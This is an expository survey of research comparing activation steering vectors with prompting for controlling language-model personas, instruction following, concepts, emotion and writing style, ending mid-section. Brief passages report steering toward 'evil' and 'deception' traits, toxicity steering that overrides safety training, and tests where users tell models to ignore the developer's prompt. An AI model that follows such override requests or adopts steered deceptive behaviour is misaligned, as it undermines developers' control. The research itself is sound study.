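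Token-specific strength seems to explain only part of the improvement. At a single layer, it adds 9 to 25 points over a trained constant vector. Applying the constant vector at every layer instead of one adds 35 to 41 points. Once every layer is steered, token-specific strength makes little further difference, lowering the score by 3 points on the smaller Llama and raising it by 5 on the larger. Apparently the model can redistribute a uniform push to the right tokens in its later layers. The constant vector does seem easier to apply too strongly.

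Much of the steering literature uses difference of means at one layer, which here reaches less than half of prompting's score. When it loses to a prompt in another experiment, the reason may be this particular method more than steering in general. Its score also depends heavily on how much incoherence the experimenter accepts. When coherence is allowed to fall to 80, the score rises from 34.8 to 74.8 on Qwen but stays below 50 on both Llamas.

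The replacement can outperform the prompt it copies here because it was trained only on answers in which prompting had worked, whereas Qwen often failed to show the trait when prompted. The comparison also somewhat favours steering, since the researchers tuned its strength for each model but used the instructions unchanged. So the Qwen result is an example of meaning (c), a more reliable way to get behaviour that the prompts already produced some of the time.

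### Instructions that one direction cannot carry

The replacement does less well on IFEval, a set of instructions that a script can check, such as writing without commas, using only lower case or answering in a data format called JSON. Heyman and Vandeputte removed the instruction from the prompt and steered towards it instead, with methods trained by likelihood. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the missing instruction. (Combining steering with the written instruction usually raises the figures further.)

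| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Replacement, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Replacement, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompting | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

On the smaller models, the best replacement scored within four points of the written instruction. On Gemma-2-9b, prompting led by 14 points. The best replacement there scored 71.9, with coherence of 82.3 compared with 94.8 for prompting. A version trained with mean squared error scored 71.3, with coherence of 95.1.

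Token-specific strength matters far more here than it did for personas. The constant vector at one layer has almost no effect on three of the four models, while the replacement at the same layer reaches 55 to 66%. This is probably because a persona affects the whole answer, while a title or a pair of quotation marks belongs in particular places. This test used only α = 1, though, so a stronger constant vector might have done better.

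Some of the remaining gap comes from instructions with a number or phrase to fill in. "Include two sections" and "include three sections" count as one type in the benchmark, and a single vector for the type can't represent the difference between them. When the five types like this are excluded, the all-layer replacement beats prompting on three models, for instance by 78.8 to 67.6 on Phi-3-mini, but still trails on Gemma-2-9b, by 78.1 to 85.4.

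For several other instructions, training by mean squared error barely reduced the error. This is probably because the prompt's interventions don't lie along one direction, so no choice of strengths can match them.

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took an activation from a prompt with ten examples and inserted it into a prompt with none, hoping to transfer the task. In Llama-7B, the inserted vector turned lower-case letters into capitals with 91% accuracy and capitals into lower case with 99%. When the task was to swap the case of each letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b", accuracy fell to 55% because the model produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. With the examples in the prompt, accuracy on this task was 100%.

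In their explanation, the vector acts like a single example. In a simplified transformer, one example limits the model to a rank-one map W, which sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. A swap needs Wx = y and Wy = x, so x and y are both multiples of that vector, and y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c must be 1 or −1. This means the map can only leave x unchanged or reverse it. The experiments fit this fairly well. With the vector, copying letters worked 98% of the time and antonyms worked 73% of the time, compared with 83% for antonyms with examples.

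A style can have the same structure. For example, a comic voice might describe trivial things grandly and grand things plainly. A vector for grand diction would make both descriptions grander. If a model had already learned this voice as a concept, a single direction might still activate it and let later layers choose grand or plain diction for each subject. The limit therefore matters most for patterns that the model has to pick up from the prompt.

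Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when a fixed vector replaces the examples in its prompt. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on eight classification tasks, including sentiment, with up to 30 examples for each. The model scored 82.7% with the examples and 63.5% without them. Replacing the examples with the average shift they caused in the final activation lowered the score to 55.7%, below the score without examples. Making the shift a linear function of the current activation raised the score to 75.2%, and computing it with a small neural network raised it to 77.7%.

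The fixed vector did so badly partly because it was added after the last layer. There, a constant vector changes each label's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the input, so it can only make the model favour certain labels for all inputs. A vector added at a middle layer doesn't have this limitation, because later layers can combine it with the input.

### How close a vector comes to a prompt

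To compare steered and prompted activations directly, Heyman and Vandeputte use a relative error:

relative error = ‖Δ(prompt) − Δ(steering)‖ / ‖Δ(prompt)‖.

The relative error is 0 if steering moved the activations exactly as the prompt did, and 1 if the steered activations are as far from the prompted ones as the unsteered ones are. In the example with shifts of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the best constant shift is 3, which misses by 6, −2, −2 and −2. The relative error over all four tokens is √48 / √84, or about 0.76, so the best constant shift removes only about a quarter of the error.

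For comparison, they calculated the same error between different instructions for the same trait. In Llama-3.2-3B, prompted for sycophancy, the all-layer replacement had a lower error than this baseline from layer 10 on, meaning that its activations were closer to the prompted ones than those from an equivalent prompt were. The other models and traits showed similar trends, and trained constant vectors at all layers also came close.

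Mishra and colleagues did not determine how close steered and prompted states can be. With these vectors, the two can be closer than the states produced by two wordings of the same request, so the lack of an exact match probably makes little difference to the generated text.

The distance between prompts is an easier standard to beat than it sounds. The replacement was trained on answers to all five instructions for a trait, so it will tend to learn something like their average. If the five scatter around a common centre in unrelated directions, any two of them are about 1.4 times as far from each other as each is from the centre. A method that learned only the average would then be closer to each prompt than the prompts are to one another. These vectors also come from training that rewards closeness, so we can infer little from their success about vectors made in other ways.

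Methods that steer at one layer, by contrast, have a relative error above 1 in that layer, which means that the steered activations are further from the prompted ones than the unsteered activations were. In later layers the error falls below 1. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly recovers its usual behaviour after the disturbance. If so, an unprecedented activation is less likely to lead to an unprecedented style, because some of the novelty may be gone before the model chooses a word. But some error remains, and the measure can't distinguish useless noise from a quality that the prompted text lacks.

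The all-layer replacement vectors and the all-layer constant vectors point in largely different directions, even at layers where both bring the activations close to those the prompt produces. It is therefore risky to infer how a prompt works from a vector that imitates it.

The persona traits here, like the "evil" vector in the prompt search by Mishra and colleagues, are dispositions more than literary styles. An evil answer could score equally well in plain modern prose or in the manner of a Victorian novel. The two traits nearest to style, humour and apathy, were used only to tune the method. Some of the IFEval instructions concern the surface of the writing, such as the ban on commas, but each covers one narrow feature. In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Heyman and Vandeputte add that they replaced single instructions, not full system prompts, the longer texts developers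 use to set a model's overall behaviour. An author's style usually involves many features at once, some of which depend on the subject. Neither a single direction nor the tests used here were designed for that.

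## Benchmark comparisons of steering and prompting

In the persona test, steering at every layer did slightly better than prompting, but the test covered only three traits. Larger comparisons cover hundreds of targets and use models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their results disagree, partly because researchers set up the comparisons differently.

### What makes a comparison fair

Researchers can adjust a steering vector's layer, strength and often its training procedure, but only the wording of a prompt. If they try a hundred settings for the vector and one wording for the prompt, the comparison favors the vector. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, ran 72 tuning experiments for each steering method they trained on smaller models and 168 for each on larger ones. This makes the comparison among steering methods fair, but they did not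 tune the prompts in a similar way.

A fair comparison also requires the two methods to produce text of similar quality. In *Steer Like the LLM*, difference-of-means vectors on Qwen2.5-7B did much worse than prompting at equal coherence, but slightly better when the coherence standard was looser.

Researchers should choose the steering strength using one set of inputs and measure the result on another. If they try many strengths on a handful of inputs, one will probably do well by luck, and its score on those inputs will overstate how well it works.

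The prompt should also be based on the same information as the vector. If a vector is computed from a hundred samples of a style, the prompt could include those samples.

### How AxBench scores a response

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested a dozen methods on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It has four sets of 500 concepts, two sets for each model. Each concept is a short description, such as "terms related to apple trees", that the model has to work into its answers to unrelated questions.

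For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini writes 72 responses that include it. Most of the steering methods learn from these and from 72 responses that don't. For the prompting test, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to put before the question, telling the model to include the concept. These instructions average 93 tokens, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026).

An LLM judge then gives each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the question and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which drops sharply if any of them is low. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5, but their harmonic mean is

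3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/0.5) = 3 / 3 = 1.0.

Because the judge gives only whole numbers, a response's overall score can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, and a 0 on any of the three scales makes it 0. Every other response scores at least 1, so a method's average tells us the minimum share of its responses that scored 0. On the 2B model, at least 82% of responses must have scored 0 with difference of means, which averages 0.178, and at least 27% with prompting, which averages 0.731.

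AxBench chooses the steering strength carefully. For each concept, it tests 14 strengths on ten questions, picks the best using five of them and reports the score on the other five. But the comparison favours steering, because the prompt has no setting to adjust and, at 93 tokens, is too short to include the 72 sample responses. A win for prompting under these rules is therefore fairly convincing, and more so than a narrow win for steering.

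### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The table gives average scores for the concepts drawn from layer 20 of each model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small addition to its weights. ReFT-r1, a trained vector, was the best steering method in the original benchmark.

| Method | Year | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 2025 | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference of means | 2025 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
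| ReFT-r1 | 2025 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 2025 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| RePS vector | 2025 | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 2025 | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 2026 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Replacement, all layers | 2026 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 2025 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

In the original benchmark, prompting beat every steering method, by a wide margin on the larger model. Later methods closed most of this gap. RePS, introduced by Wu, Yu and colleagues, adds one vector at one layer, as difference of means does, but it trains the vector on pairs of responses to the same question, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the response with the concept more likely than the other, and removing its direction from the activations does the reverse.

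On the 9B model, RePS scores 0.892 and difference of means scores 0.322, so most of the weakness of difference of means there came from the choice of vector, not from the limits of adding a vector. An earlier method, BiPO, also trains on pairs but discourages the steered model from straying far from the original, and it scored only 0.173 and 0.217. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that this restraint explains the low scores, because steering often aims at text the original model would almost never write, such as programming advice that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

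HyperSteer trains a second network that takes the steering instruction and the user's question and produces a matching intervention. This is closer to translating a prompt into activations than to using a fixed vector. The all-layer replacement, which learns to copy a prompt's effect with a different strength at each token, scores highest in the table on both models. It beats prompting because its answers include the concept more fully, but on the 2B model they are noticeably less relevant to the question.

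Some of these leads are small enough to be chance. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares two other trained methods on 500 AxBench concepts and reports an uncertainty of about ±0.025 in the difference between them. If the other comparisons are about as noisy, HyperSteer's leads over prompting (0.011 and 0.016) could easily be chance, but the replacement's leads (0.140 and 0.045) probably aren't.

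Better training has also improved the fine-tuning baseline. In the same paper, LoRA scored 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, up from 0.641 in the original benchmark. The prompting scores in these comparisons still date from January 2025. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* repeated the prompting test on the 9B model and got 1.079, almost exactly the original score. That score is therefore reliable, but it measures only one way of writing prompts, while researchers spent nearly two years improving the competing methods.

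Prompting also has a larger lead over RePS on bigger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 100 of the concepts on two Gemma-3 models. Prompting scored 1.486 and the RePS vector 1.230 on Gemma-3-12B, and they scored 1.547 and 1.269 on Gemma-3-27B. The gap was 0.18 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.28 on Gemma-3-27B, although the larger models also wrote longer responses. Heyman and Vandeputte ran AxBench only on the two Gemma-2 models, so their method's lead may not hold for larger models.

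### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have the lowest scores in the table, though many researchers had hoped they would supply ready-made steering vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to convert an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the activation from that list. Each position in the list is called a feature and has its own direction in activation space. Some features respond to a recognisable subject, such as baseball, and adding the direction of one of these features to the model's activations tends to make the model write about that subject.

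A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one represents. They usually have a language model generate a tentative description from the texts that activate the feature. AxBench took its concepts from a public list of these descriptions.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that bad labels explain much of the poor result. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports, where users tag their posts by topic. For each tag, they looked for features of Gemma-2-9B that were active on posts with the tag and mostly inactive on others. They removed features that seemed to have little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

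For several forums, the relabelled features steered about as well as the original LoRA baseline. Prompting also improved, probably because "baseball" is easier to follow than a muddled machine-written description, and it stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore call their paper a partial rebuttal. They also describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products. Their test somewhat favours the features because it includes only topics for which they had found a good match.

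The paper also gives reasons to doubt the judge's scores. The judge gave several steered responses 0 for the concept, and therefore 0 overall, even though they were clearly about the target topic. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects of the responses more generously than the judge did. The trial found no clear sign that the judge is biased toward one method, but it was too small to rule this out.

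### Topics and styles

Few of the concepts in AxBench are what a writer would call style. Many are topics, and others concern particular tokens or kinds of content, such as code with syntax errors. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the list is skewed towards single-token concepts and misses more abstract ones.

This probably puts constant steering at a disadvantage, as with the formatting instructions in IFEval. An answer about tax returns needs only one sentence on apple trees, and steering towards them throughout makes the answer less relevant. Constant steering towards formality or sadness should do less harm.

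*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) offers some support for this. It applies AxBench's scoring to Bloom's taxonomy, a scale teachers use that runs from recalling facts to creating something new. At the "understand" level, a difference-of-means vector scored 0.752, far above its scores on AxBench's own concepts, and the paper's own method scored 0.950. The set-ups differ, so this is only a hint. All the methods scored poorly (below 0.51) at the lowest level, "remember", because stating a fact plainly requires the model to stop elaborating.

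### Summaries with a chosen tone or reading level

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested targets closer to style. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They tried to control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of the models' summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers.

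Each steering vector was a difference of means from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in the target property. The prompts asked for a summary and added an instruction, such as to use simple language or to emphasise optimistic viewpoints. Automatic measures, including word lists and trained classifiers, scored the results.

Steering generally outperformed prompting on small models, and the two performed about equally on large ones. Both methods improved with model size, but prompting improved more. The table gives average scores for the one-billion-parameter Llama on news articles.

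| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Readability is the closest of the four to style in the narrow sense, and steering has no real advantage there, even on this small model. Steering at strength 1 simplifies the text about as much as the prompt does, and steering at strength 2 simplifies it less. A prompt for complex language raises the score to 7.19, while steering at strength −2 raises it only to 6.69.

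Steering's lead on small models therefore comes mostly from topic and sentiment, and it appears at strength 2. The test compares a vector at this high strength with only an ordinary instruction. A stronger prompt, such as a request for a glowing summary, might have raised the sentiment score well above 0.27.

Prompting had almost no effect on the quality of the summaries, but steering at strengths above 2 damaged it substantially. The models first made up facts that suited the target, such as happy events the article never mentioned, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. They made up facts much more often when steered for sentiment than for readability, presumably because a writer can simplify a story without changing what happens in it. Most experiments tested no strengths between 2 and 5, so the damage could begin anywhere in that range.

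Toxicity was an exception. The models' safety training worked against the vector, and at strengths high enough to overcome it, the summaries often collapsed into loops of toxic words. Quality began to decline above strength 1. Larger models withstood strong steering better than small ones on all the properties.

Braun and colleagues also tried leaving out the vector at tokens whose activations already showed the property more strongly than the average training sample. This reduced the damage but weakened the effect. They got the strongest control by combining steering with a prompt.

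They conclude that steering suits broad properties such as sentiment and style, and that prompting remains better for specific instructions. The readability results support only part of this, since they suggest that a vector can match a simple style instruction but not that it can do better.

### Truthfulness vectors for Gemini

A Google DeepMind project on Gemini by Kurzeja and Alex Turner, who led *Activation Addition*, illustrates why the strength of the prompt matters. They used BiPO, which they call BiDPO, to train vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. To give the prompt the same information, they put all 256 questions and their answers before each new question.

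On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and the prompt by only 4. On the second version of Gemini 1.5, the vector still added 17.6 points, bringing accuracy to 92.6%, but the prompt now reached 95%. The first version had been much worse at learning from examples, and the vector's earlier lead had depended on this weakness. A team inside Google likewise strongly preferred steered outputs on the first version and prompted outputs on the second.

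Turner calls the result "largely negative". It is stronger evidence that steering had no advantage than that prompting was better, because the validation set contained only 256 questions and the gap between 92.6% and 95% is about six questions. The project also used a training method that did badly on AxBench, and RePS might have done better. Choosing the right answer from a list is also very different from writing in a particular style.

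The team also discovered that reversed labels in another dataset had made steering look better than it was. The vectors had seemed to help the model recognise made-up answers in that dataset, raising its score from 25% to 56% in one case.

### Running costs and resistance to users

A vector takes up no room in the context window, but this saves little memory or computation. In *On representation steering*, Wu (2025) estimates the difference for a typical model with seven billion parameters and a context of about 4,000 tokens. A 100-token prompt adds about 2.5% to the memory needed for the context, compared with 0.02% for a vector. Either adds well under 1% to the computation. Wu, who also led the work on AxBench, advises researchers to start with a prompt and to claim that steering uses fewer resources only if they have measured it.

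Steering has a clearer advantage when users try to override a developer's instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues used prompts and vectors to stop models from following 20 rules about their output, then had users tell the models to ignore the developer's prompt. On Gemma-3-12B, the better of two prompt placements scored 0.427 and the RePS vector scored 0.870. On Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 0.275 and 0.734. The larger model follows instructions better, including instructions to disregard earlier ones.

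When nobody tried to override the instructions, prompts kept AxBench concepts out of the text better than vectors did, scoring 1.297 against 1.035 on the 12B model. A vector would therefore mainly help a developer who wants to keep a habit out of the model's writing even when users ask for it. This is a type (c) advantage, because the prompt can produce the same behaviour until someone overrides it.

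### Continuous control of style

In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) argue that prompting offers only coarse categories, such as "beginner" and "expert", and that its effects change unpredictably when a user rewords the prompt. They built a steering method meant to work like a dial.

One method for making a formality vector uses LoRA to fine-tune one copy of the model on formal text and another on informal text. It then runs the same text through the original model and a fine-tuned copy and subtracts the activations. Because the content is identical in both runs, it should largely cancel. This addresses the problem that Konen and colleagues had with restaurant reviews, without requiring pairs of texts with the same meaning. To remove the remaining content, the method keeps only the eight directions along which the differences vary most. It then takes the geometric median, a kind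 of average that is less affected by unusual samples.

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4.1 rated answers from 1 to 10 as the steering strength varied between −40 and 40. Formality and conceptual difficulty both rose roughly linearly with strength, while relevance and fluency stayed high except near the extremes. In the main comparison, steering in opposite directions gave average difficulty scores of 2.77 and 8.42, and average formality scores of 2.22 and 8.61.

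One question was whether electric and magnetic fields affect time and space. At a simple setting, the model explained how fields affect the movement of particles. It discussed the curvature of spacetime at a middle setting and introduced the Einstein–Maxwell equations at a difficult one. The change is gradual, but it affects the content as well as the style.

Steering also affects scientific accuracy. Answers steered towards difficulty scored 8.59, and those steered towards simplicity scored 6.85. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 7.44 and 4.06. A good teacher can simplify an explanation without making it wrong, so some of the range of difficulty that steering produces comes at the expense of the answer's content.

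Prompts may also offer graded control over style. A user can ask for a formality of seven out of ten or for an explanation suited to a particular school year, or can mix formal and informal examples in different proportions. These settings change in steps, but the steps may be too small for a reader to notice. The size of the steps matters less than whether the writing changes steadily from one setting to the next.

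Wang and colleagues list a plain instruction among their baselines but report no score for it on difficulty or formality. Their only reported comparison with a prompt is on toxicity in Llama-2-7B. Toxicity rose slightly with the prompt, from 0.181 to 0.191, and fell to 0.061 with steering. A fairer test of steering as a graded control would compare ten graded instructions with ten steering strengths and measure how evenly each set changes formality at equal accuracy and fluency. It would also need to count the effort of calibrating the strength.

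Even if steering gave smoother control over style, it would only provide finer steps between styles that prompts already produce. Results at the extremes are more relevant to whether steering can produce a new style. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that blends two fine-tuned models, and its output collapsed when they pushed the blend beyond either model. Their steering vector has no such endpoints, so it might make text more formal than any of its training samples. They did not compare its most formal output with the model's output when prompted for extreme formality.

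## Surveys of which styles a single vector can produce

Most benchmark comparisons cover topics, formats or a handful of traits, and each uses its own method, so it is hard to tell which styles steering works for. A few surveys apply one method to many styles. Nearly all of them use difference-of-means vectors, the simplest kind, so a style that fails in these surveys might still work with a better vector.

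### Sentiment, emotion and Shakespeare

Konen and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to survey which styles a single vector can produce, testing their sentiment, emotion and Shakespearean vectors on 99 prompts. Fifty prompts asked for a fact, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and the other 49 left room for opinion or invention, such as "Describe a piece of artwork". Automatic classifiers scored the answers for sentiment and emotion.

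On the open prompts, stronger steering generally raised the score for the target sentiment or emotion, and positive sentiment was easier to produce than negative. The scores hardly changed on the factual prompts, which is unsurprising because an answer such as "Leonardo da Vinci" leaves little room for emotion. A vector's success therefore depends on the question as well as the style.

The researchers also tried adding "Write the answer in a positive manner", or the equivalent for another style, to the prompt. This barely changed the sentiment of the answers but had a much larger effect on emotion. The sentiment result favours steering, but the comparison used only a one-sentence instruction and an early instruction-following model.

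The paper gives examples of the Shakespearean answers but does not score them. In one example, the steered model defined happiness as a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow". The wording is old-fashioned, but it sounds more like a sermon than a play. The vector may have captured an old, solemn tone more than anything specific to Shakespeare.

Konen and colleagues also trained vectors to make the model reproduce individual sentences in the target style. Training took 100 to 150 hours per dataset, compared with at most eight hours to record activations, and the trained vectors steered less strongly. Later surveys have mostly used recorded activations.

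### Human ratings of emotional tone

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate steered texts, because a classifier might respond to a few emotional words that a reader would find unconvincing. The team, which includes several of the researchers behind the 2024 vectors, steered an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B at every layer. The vectors came from about 54,000 Reddit comments with emotion labels.

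The 190 raters were all native English speakers. Each read answers to one of 19 prompts, steered towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They rated every answer from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility. The table gives the average rating for the target emotion. The last column gives the correlation between the human ratings and a classifier's scores across the eight strengths.

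| Target emotion | No steering | Strength 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

Steering conveyed five of the six emotions but did not convey surprise at all. Joy rose least of the five, partly because the unsteered answers were already fairly cheerful, and peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30. Surprise probably didn't fail for lack of data, because its vector came from 5,839 comments and the successful fear vector came from only 814. Surprise is a reaction to something unexpected, so a change of tone may not be enough to convey it.

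Most of the highest emotion ratings come from texts that were harder to understand. Comprehensibility stayed steady up to a strength of about 0.15 and then declined, most steeply for disgust and surprise. The best usable strength is therefore well below the strength in the table, and the emotions are weaker at that lower strength.

Steering towards one emotion also produced others. Raters found texts steered towards anger angrier, but also sadder and more disgusted. Diallo and colleagues attribute this to how people perceive emotions, which often overlap. But the classifier scored these texts higher for disgust (just above 0.5) than for anger (about 0.2), so the anger vector probably adds some disgust to the text itself.

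The correlations between classifier scores and human ratings average 0.776. The paper's abstract describes this as agreement about quality, but the scores and ratings are for emotion. The correlation also measures only whether the two rise and fall together. For disgust and fear, the classifier's scores approached their maximum, while the average human rating never reached 5 out of 7. A classifier can therefore show fairly well whether a vector works, but it may exaggerate how strong the emotion seems to a reader.

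The study shows that people can perceive steered emotion. But the raters saw no prompted texts, and asking the model for a frightened or disgusted answer might have produced the same ratings with less damage to the text.

### Fifty behaviours on one model

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) did compare steering with prompting, and it covered a much wider range of targets. It tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing to impersonating Albert Einstein. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts to elicit it and five to elicit the opposite or neutral behaviour, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. The steering vector was the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15. For comparison, the prompting method used one line, "You are [persona description]", followed by the question.

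GPT-4.1 judged how strongly each answer showed the target, from 0 to 100.

| Category | Example | Steering | One-line prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

In a fifth category, style and format cues, steering produced double spacing well but was often worse than the prompt at producing capital letters.

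Bas and Novak also varied the steering strength from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, such as extraversion or sounding like a pirate, trait expression rose to a peak at low to moderate strengths and then fell. One likely reason for the fall is that a text has to make some sense before it can express a trait. A minority of behaviours, mainly formatting cues, benefited from stronger steering.

Steering made the answers much less relevant and coherent. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. These averages cover all the trials. If the trials include the highest strengths, at which both scores approached zero, the loss at a sensible strength would be smaller. Bas and Novak don't report relevance and coherence at the strength that gave each trait its best score,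 so it is hard to say how much of either was lost in reaching the 90.8 for personality.

The survey also tested whether a vector's performance depends on how sharply its positive and negative examples differ and on how many examples there are. How sharply they differed did not predict how well the vector worked (the correlation was −0.045 over the 50 behaviours). Using more examples did help, at least with a "vegan" persona: vectors made from small datasets did best at low strengths, but those made from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed.

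### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A trait such as neuroticism changes how a model says things, so a single vector can produce it. To impersonate Marie Curie, the model also needs facts about her life and work, which they argue a vector can't supply.

The comparison with prompts gives this some support. A single-line prompt is a weak baseline, yet it beat steering by 38 points on public figures, and a more detailed prompt would presumably widen the gap. Steering led by only 2.9 points on personality traits, and a few extra sentences in the prompt might erase that lead.

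Like a steering vector, a prompt that says "You are Marie Curie" doesn't supply any biography. The name lets the model retrieve facts already stored in its weights, so how well a vector can imitate her depends on whether it can trigger the same retrieval.

A single vector can make a model look up simple facts. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 16 relations, such as a country and its capital, an athlete and their sport, or a word and its opposite. They recorded activations just before the model gave its answer, when it had worked out which relation to apply. Given a country and one of these vectors, a model with no other instructions could reply with the capital. The vector is an average over many countries and can't contain every capital, so it must make the model look up the right one.

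Impersonation is harder because it requires hundreds of facts about a person's life as well as their way of speaking. Taking the difference of means may also remove much of this information. If one answer mentions radium and another mentions Warsaw, averaging preserves what the answers have in common and dilutes the rest. This would explain the poor result even if there is no general limit on what vectors can retrieve.

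The steering method is another possible cause. Bas and Novak steered only at layer 15 and acknowledge that different behaviours may need different layers. In the persona tests of *Steer Like the LLM*, constant vectors trained for every layer scored more than twice as high as a difference-of-means vector at one layer. No one has tried this on the public figures Bas and Novak used.

The paper's results also only partly fit the explanation. Across steering strengths, persona archetypes and format cues peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of the order in the main comparison. The pirate style may therefore do poorly as much because of a badly chosen strength as because of missing knowledge.

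Vectors can also fail at styles that need no knowledge. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tests the same kind of target at three levels of detail and scores the results from 0 to 4. On Gemma-2-9B, a difference-of-means vector scored 2.98 for broad language features such as redundancy, slightly higher than a written instruction, which scored 2.72. For exact markers, such as including the characters "(i.e.,", the vector scored 0.14 and the instruction scored 3.21. A vector trained with RePS reached 2.00 on the markers, so the choice of vector explains much of this failure, though not all.

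The evidence supports only the conclusion that a difference-of-means vector at a single middle layer is good at producing broad dispositions and bad at imitating a particular person. It doesn't establish Bas and Novak's broader conclusion that knowledge separates the two cases.

### Thirty-six writing preferences

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) surveys targets much closer to style in the narrow sense. Its 36 targets are preferences from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing, and include archaic language, alliteration, short punchy sentences and the manner of an old radio broadcast. The models are Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

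For each preference, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions that encourage or discourage it and short questions on everyday subjects, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model to be steered answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers. The researchers then chose the layer (16 or 20) and strength that expressed the preference most while keeping coherence at 75 or above. They tested each setting on only five questions, so some of the choices may partly reflect chance.

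Six preferences were among the ten best on both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions, and capital letters for emphasis. Another six were among the ten worst on both: rhyme, screenplay, tweet style, third-person narration, a question-and-answer structure, and conditional expressions. Others depended on the model, with emojis working very well on Qwen and onomatopoeia on Llama. When a vector worked poorly, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often showed no sign of the style.

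Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that affect a whole text and resemble what models usually write. Bullet points and a formal tone fit this description. Rhyme, by contrast, matters mainly at the ends of lines.

But several results don't fit. Rhetorical questions and emphatic capitals are easy to steer even though they affect only a sentence or a few words, while third-person narration and screenplay form are hard even though they affect the whole text. Whether the feature can go almost anywhere may matter more. A model can add a rhetorical question at the start or end of a paragraph, and steering at every token gives it many chances to do so. A rhyme has to come at a certain point and match a certain earlier word.

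Some styles may also fit the test questions poorly. For example, an answer about how to improve one's public speaking has little story to narrate in the third person.

The study has no prompting baseline, so its ranking compares vectors only with one another. The lowest-ranked preferences may also be hard to achieve with a prompt, and prompting may still work better than a vector for the highest-ranked ones.

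### Steering a rhyme at one word

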